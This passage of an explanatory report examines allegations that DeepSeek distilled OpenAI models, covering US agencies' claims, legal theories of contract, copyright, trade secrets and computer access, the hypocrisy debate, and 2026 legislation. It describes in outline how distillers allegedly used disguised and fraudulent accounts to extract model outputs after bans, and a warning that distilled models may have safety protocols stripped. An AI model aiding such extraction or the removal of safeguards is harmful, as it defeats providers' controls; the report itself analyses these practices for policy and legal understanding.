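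| February 2025 | Claude 3.7 |
| April 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview, Gemini 2.5 Flash Preview, "GPT-4 Nano" (GPT-4.1 nano) |
| May 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4 |
| July 2025 | Grok 4 |
| August 2025 | Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 |
| September 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |

Nine of the twelve models came out after both V3 and R1, so DeepSeek cannot have used them to train the versions it released that winter. GPT-4 and GPT-4o are the clear exceptions, and GPT-4o mini may be another. The agencies' dates are also inconsistent, because the period they describe ends in mid-2025, before GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were public.

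The agencies may be using "R1" and "V3" for whole families of models. DeepSeek released an updated V3 in March 2025, and V3.1 and V3.2 later that year. It also updated R1 in mid-2025, and some developers then claimed that it had taken material from Google's Gemini, according to FDD. That would fit the two April previews of Gemini. If the names do cover whole families, most of the list is possible, but it mainly concerns models later than the one that called itself ChatGPT, and the inconsistency over mid-2025 remains unexplained. The agencies may have merged records from different periods. A mistake in the part of the list that outsiders can check is a reason to be cautious about the rest.

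The remaining allegation about the original V3 is that DeepSeek distilled GPT-4 and GPT-4o in late 2024. This matches what Microsoft's researchers reportedly saw and may be the same incident. In their section on DeepSeek, the agencies do not give the basis for their allegations or say how many exchanges the company made. The advisory is important new evidence if the agencies have their own intelligence, but if they relied on the American companies, it largely repeats the earlier allegations with the government's endorsement.

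The skills that DeepSeek allegedly took include question answering, the abilities of an assistant, and creative and professional writing. The House committee's account had focused on reasoning, but users noticed V3's resemblance to ChatGPT in these kinds of ordinary chat. The list also conflicts with DeepSeek's statement that its own V2.5 model wrote the creative writing and simple question examples used to fine-tune V3. But the agencies don't specify which skills came from which American model or went into which version of V3.

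The agencies also call DeepSeek's stated training cost of $5.6 million "misleading" because it leaves out the true cost of data acquired through distillation. The figure does leave that out, but buying the answers would probably have cost little. In late 2024 OpenAI charged $10 for a million tokens of GPT-4o's output. If GPT-4o had written all 1.5 million of V3's fine-tuning examples, at an assumed 1,000 tokens each, the output would have cost about $15,000, or 0.3% of DeepSeek's figure. Long reasoning from a more expensive model would have cost many times more. The agencies' objection is stronger if they mean what DeepSeek would have had to spend to produce equally good answers itself, but they give no estimate of that amount.

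### DeepSeek's silence and China's replies

DeepSeek did not immediately respond to Bloomberg's request for comment in January 2025. It did not immediately respond to the advisory either, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Says Alibaba, DeepSeek Have 'Systematically' Siphoned AI Models*. It has come closest to answering in what it wrote about web pages in the R1 paper and what it told *Nature*'s referees, but neither statement addresses the accounts that OpenAI and Microsoft say they found.

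The Chinese government has replied more readily. In April 2026, the US State Department ordered a worldwide diplomatic warning about alleged theft by DeepSeek and other Chinese companies. The Chinese embassy in Washington called the accusations baseless, according to Dawn's *US State Department orders global warning about alleged AI theft by DeepSeek*. Lawfare reported that the embassy had earlier dismissed similar accusations from the White House as "pure slander". After the September advisory, embassy spokesperson Liu Chang called the claims a "deliberate attack on China's development and progress in the AI industry".

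These replies reject the accusations as a whole without disputing who held the accounts or what they were for. If DeepSeek has an innocent explanation for the traffic of autumn 2024, such as a large round of tests, it could describe the tests and the accounts it used for them. Its failure to do so counts only slightly against it, because lawyers often advise companies that might be sued to say nothing.

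## Whether training on ChatGPT's answers breaks a contract or a law, and whether OpenAI can fairly object

Even if DeepSeek did everything OpenAI alleges, OpenAI could struggle to win a lawsuit. Its best claim is breach of contract, which requires DeepSeek, or someone working for it, to have held an OpenAI account. American courts also disagree about whether to enforce the kind of promise OpenAI's customers make.

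### What OpenAI's customers agree to

OpenAI's consumer terms let users own ChatGPT's answers but, since March 2023, have forbidden using them to develop competing models. Henderson and Lemley (2025), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, quote the terms of 11 December 2024, two weeks before V3's release, under which users "own the Output" and OpenAI transfers to them all its rights in it, "if any".

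Separate business terms cover the API. Under OpenAI's *Business terms* (2023), customers agree not to use output to develop AI models "that compete with our products and services", with some exceptions. The *Business terms* still contained this ban in June 2026, and OpenAI's *Education terms* had a similar one.

The two clauses are compatible, because a person can own something and still promise not to use it in a certain way. But such a promise binds only the person who made it. OpenAI gave up ownership, which would have given it rights against everyone, so it can enforce its rule only against its own customers.

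Anyone who collected answers through an account had to accept the ban, which covers more than copying text into a training set. When GPT-4 grades another model's answer, the grade is also output, so using such grades to choose training data, as OpenAI alleges DeepSeek did, would break the terms too. Read literally, the ban might even cover the comparison tests that DeepSeek openly ran with OpenAI's models, since developers use test results to improve their own models.

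By contrast, a developer who downloads a public dataset of ChatGPT conversations, or collects posted answers from the web, has promised OpenAI nothing. Whoever made the dataset may have broken the terms, but Henderson and Lemley point out that OpenAI attaches no contract to the text itself that would bind later users. DeepSeek had probably accepted OpenAI's terms at some point, because it used the API for tests. However, the ban covers answers that OpenAI gives to the customer, and the answers on web pages had been given to other people, who posted them. If DeepSeek's account of V3's pre-training is accurate, it did not break OpenAI's terms by using the OpenAI text it found on those pages.

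### Breach of contract

OpenAI would have to connect the accounts to DeepSeek and show that DeepSeek used the answers to develop a competing model. Account records can establish the connection, but the evidence of use is probably on DeepSeek's computers in China. An American court could order DeepSeek to hand over its training data but would have little power to enforce the order. If the court responded by ruling for OpenAI, OpenAI would have difficulty collecting the judgment.

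Intermediaries would complicate the case further. Henderson and Lemley think that a customer who runs queries for someone else probably does not break OpenAI's terms by passing on the answers, and that the recipient never agreed to those terms. OpenAI would have a stronger case if it could show that the customer worked with DeepSeek to get around the ban.

OpenAI would also have to show how much money it lost. It presumably received its normal fees for the answers, so its real complaint is that DeepSeek took business from it. But DeepSeek's low prices, open weights and own research also attracted customers, and a court would have to estimate how many came because of OpenAI's text.

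The hardest legal question is whether federal copyright law pre-empts, or overrides, a contract that forbids copying. In the US, state law governs contracts and gives way to federal law where the two conflict. Congress decided which texts get the exclusive rights of copyright and left everyone free to copy the rest. A company whose standard terms stop millions of users from copying unprotected text might be using contract law to recreate a right that Congress withheld.

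Federal appeals courts disagree about whether copyright law pre-empts contracts that restrict copying. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), the Seventh Circuit held that an ordinary contract between two parties is not equivalent to copyright and so is not pre-empted, and many courts have followed it. The Second Circuit ruled the other way in 2022, after the lyrics website Genius accused Google of copying its transcriptions in breach of its terms. Genius did not own the lyrics, and the court held that copyright law pre-empted its claim. Henderson and Lemley consider distillation almost the same situation, because OpenAI is also trying to control the copying of text it does not own.

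A 2024 ruling in California, where OpenAI is based, is even less favourable to OpenAI. The social media company X had sued Bright Data for scraping public posts and selling them. Judge William Alsup ruled that X was using its terms to create a private copyright system that conflicted with the one Congress enacted. He also objected that the terms would deprive people of fair use, the rule that allows some copying of protected work without permission. Henderson and Lemley think all his objections apply to OpenAI's ban.

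OpenAI could argue that its case differs from Bright Data's. Alsup's ruling did not cover contracts negotiated between two sophisticated companies, and DeepSeek is a sophisticated company. Bright Data collected existing posts that anyone could see, whereas DeepSeek, if the allegations are correct, requested answers that OpenAI's computers generated for it. But DeepSeek did not negotiate OpenAI's standard terms, so a court could reasonably decide either way. Henderson and Lemley themselves accept that some terms may be enforceable against a user who really agreed to them.

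A judge might also refuse to enforce the ban because it restricts competition. California law voids agreements not to compete, but that rule is strictest for employees. In *Ixchel v. Biogen* (2020), the state's Supreme Court held that judges should weigh the good and bad effects of such restraints between businesses. OpenAI could argue that its customers can still build rival models if they train them on other data.

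### Copyright, trade secrets and computer access

Copyright would be more useful to OpenAI than a contract, because it would also apply to people who never accepted its terms. But American copyright requires a human author. The US Copyright Office applied this rule to AI output in 2023 and again in a January 2025 report, which concluded that a person who writes a prompt does not normally control the result enough to be its author. If anyone has a copyright in a ChatGPT answer, it is probably a user who contributed something creative to it. OpenAI has also transferred any rights of its own to the user. Anthropic does the same only for users who comply with its terms, but that condition helps Anthropic only if it has any rights in the output to begin with.

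A trade secret is valuable information that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. ChatGPT's ordinary answers hardly qualify, because OpenAI gives them to anyone who asks. OpenAI's methods may qualify, but the law allows reverse engineering, or working out how a product operates by studying it. Henderson and Lemley doubt that OpenAI could take away this freedom with standard terms.

OpenAI has a better trade-secret argument about its models' hidden reasoning, which is closer to a real secret. It has threatened to ban users who try to extract that reasoning, but this matters more for R1 than for V3. For ordinary answers, OpenAI could cite *Compulife v. Newman* (2020), where the Eleventh Circuit held that a database of insurance quotes could be a trade secret even though anyone could look up a single quote, and that copying a huge number of quotes by machine could be improper. ChatGPT's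 answers are different because there is no finished database of them for a customer to copy.

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking, punishes people who access a computer without authorisation or go beyond the access they have. Companies used to invoke it against anyone who broke a website's rules. The Supreme Court ended most of these claims in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), when it held that people who may use a system do not break this law merely by using it for a forbidden purpose. Training a rival model on answers obtained through a valid account therefore does not violate the Act.

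Regaining access after a ban might violate the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), the Ninth Circuit found a company liable under that law for continuing to collect data after Facebook had told it to stop and blocked its internet addresses. OpenAI says that DeepSeek's staff disguised the source of their requests, but it would also need to show that it had clearly barred DeepSeek beforehand. Microsoft and OpenAI apparently blocked the accounts used in autumn 2024 only after the suspicious traffic had begun, so the claim is weaker for data that could have been used to train V3 than for anything DeepSeek collected later.

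### The word "unlawful" and the absence of a lawsuit

The House committee accused DeepSeek of "unlawful model distillation techniques". The aliases and disguised payments it describes best fit a breach of contract, which is not a crime. Fraud would better justify the word "unlawful". In *Kousisis v. United States* (2025), the Supreme Court held that lying to get someone to make a deal can be wire fraud even if the liar doesn't intend to cause a financial loss. Prosecutors would still have to show that access to a model counts as property and that the lies mattered to OpenAI's decision to sell it. On the public evidence, "unlawful" plausibly describes how DeepSeek allegedly obtained the answers, but not distillation itself.

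The White House may also doubt that existing law is enough. Its April 2026 memo on distillation treats the hacking and trade-secret laws as inadequate against large-scale campaigns, according to *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新* (何, 2026).

When Henderson and Lemley wrote in 2025, no model developer had sought damages or a court order to enforce such terms. OpenAI is known to have blocked accounts and complained to Congress about DeepSeek, but not to have sued. Besides the difficulty of winning, it has other good reasons not to sue. Losing on pre-emption could weaken every AI company's terms, and winning would help websites whose own terms forbid scraping. OpenAI gets much of its training data from the web, so it might lose more from that precedent than it could recover from DeepSeek.

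### The charge of hypocrisy

OpenAI's complaint struck many people as hypocritical. The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models* reports that the two companies are complaining about data theft, and adds, "yes, you read that right". The argument behind the sarcasm has three premises:

- OpenAI trained its models on other people's work without their permission.
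- It defends this training as fair use.
- It objects when another company trains on ChatGPT's answers without OpenAI's permission.

Unless the two cases differ in some way that matters, OpenAI must either drop its objection or stop defending its own training.

The premises are largely true. OpenAI has bought licences from some publishers, including the Associated Press and Axel Springer, but it trained on far more text than these cover. Before the dispute with DeepSeek, it argued fair use in court against the *New York Times*, and in the same filing accused the newspaper of using "deceptive prompts that blatantly violate OpenAI's terms of use" to make ChatGPT reproduce articles.

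However, if both companies took something they had no right to, OpenAI's hypocrisy doesn't excuse DeepSeek. It also matters whether OpenAI's fair use defence is correct, which American courts have not settled.

Three federal judges reached different results in 2025. Alsup held that Anthropic's training on books was fair use but that keeping a library of pirated copies was not, and Anthropic later agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle. Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta because the authors suing it had offered too little evidence of harm to their sales, but he thought such training would be illegal in many circumstances. Judge Stephanos Bibas ruled against Ross Intelligence, which had used Westlaw's summaries of court rulings to build a competing legal research service. In May 2025 the Copyright Office concluded that whether training is fair use depends on the case. It thought companies exceed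 fair use when they use vast numbers of works commercially to produce competing content, especially if they obtained the works illegally.

The *New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, and in April 2025 Judge Sidney Stein allowed the newspaper's main copyright claims to proceed. By the end of 2025, no American court had decided whether OpenAI's own training was fair use. In October 2026, American AI companies still faced several lawsuits from media organisations and artists over training data, according to Johnson (2026, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*).

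OpenAI's defenders can reply that its customers accepted a contract, while OpenAI made no such promise to the newspapers and bloggers whose work it used. That difference matters if DeepSeek collected the answers through accounts. It doesn't apply to a developer who found them on the web, where OpenAI got much of its own data. Websites have terms too, and Henderson and Lemley cite reports that OpenAI trained on YouTube videos, which YouTube's terms may forbid. A company whose crawler never logs in may not have legally accepted those terms, but if OpenAI made that argument, it would be relying on a technicality while asking others to respect its wishes.

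Evasion is a stronger ground for complaint. If DeepSeek's staff hid who they were because OpenAI would otherwise have refused them, they deceived the company, and that is wrong whether or not training on the answers is fair. Just Security reports that new accounts replaced banned Anthropic accounts within hours, and that one network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. That evidence concerns Claude and several Chinese companies, but OpenAI alleges similar concealment by DeepSeek. OpenAI's own conduct is also in dispute, because authors suing it allege that it downloaded pirated books. It would be fair to apply Alsup's distinction between training on a book and pirating it to both companies.

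The last reply is that DeepSeek used ChatGPT's answers to build a direct competitor, while ChatGPT does something different from a newspaper. The ruling against Ross shows that judges take direct competition seriously. But the *Times* argues that ChatGPT competes with it too, by giving readers information they would otherwise get from its articles. If OpenAI complains of harm from competition, it strengthens the newspaper's case. OpenAI is also in a weaker position than the *Times*, because the *Times* owns the copyright in its articles and OpenAI has given its users whatever rights it had in ChatGPT's answers. And if DeepSeek used paid accounts, it at least paid for the answers.

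OpenAI can therefore fairly object if DeepSeek lied to get access and broke a promise. It has much less ground to object to the training itself, as long as OpenAI says that training on other people's text without permission is fair.

### The government's response in 2026

The US government has treated distillation by Chinese companies mainly as a threat to national security, which leaves open who owns the answers. On 23 April 2026 Michael Kratsios, President Trump's chief science and technology adviser, accused foreign entities "principally based in China" in a memo of industrial-scale campaigns to copy American models. According to AP's *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies exploiting AI models* (2026), he promised the administration would work with American AI companies to identify such activity. ASIS International reports that he also warned that distillers could "deliberately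 strip security protocols" from the models they make. The State Department took the warning to other governments in a cable the same month. Neither the memo nor the cable makes distillation illegal.

China's Ministry of Commerce responded to the joint advisory in September by calling distillation a neutral and widely used technique, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*. That description is accurate, but the response, like the embassy's replies, does not explain the accounts.

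Congress has considered giving the government new powers. The main bill is the U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), or H.R. 8283, which Bill Huizenga and John Moolenaar introduced on 15 April. It concerns foreign adversaries that extract technical features of closed American models. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* explains that the bill would require the government to assess such attacks and publish a list of those responsible, and would allow sanctions against them. Sanctions could hurt even a Chinese company that would ignore an American court judgment, because they can cut it off from American suppliers and customers.

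Critics of the bill think it relies too heavily on violations of terms of service, 何 reports. Companies write these terms themselves and can change them at any time, and the government could punish breaches of a ban that courts might refuse to enforce. The critics would limit the bill to systematic extraction combined with deliberate account fraud, which is also the conduct OpenAI has the best grounds to complain about. They also want the government to publish a summary of the evidence for each accusation, because they worry it could put a company on the list mainly on the word of its American competitors.

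The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill on 22 April by 43 votes to 0, according to The Lobby's *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*. In June Huizenga offered its text as an amendment to a larger bill (House Rules Committee, *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*, 2026). The bill had apparently not become law by 15 November, when Hansen (2026), in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, was still urging the government to pass it.

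In October, two other House members proposed the AI Cyber Defense Act, which would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology write voluntary guidance on preventing distillation attacks from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Johnson notes that the institute would first have to define a distillation attack and distinguish it from the ordinary sharing among developers of open models.
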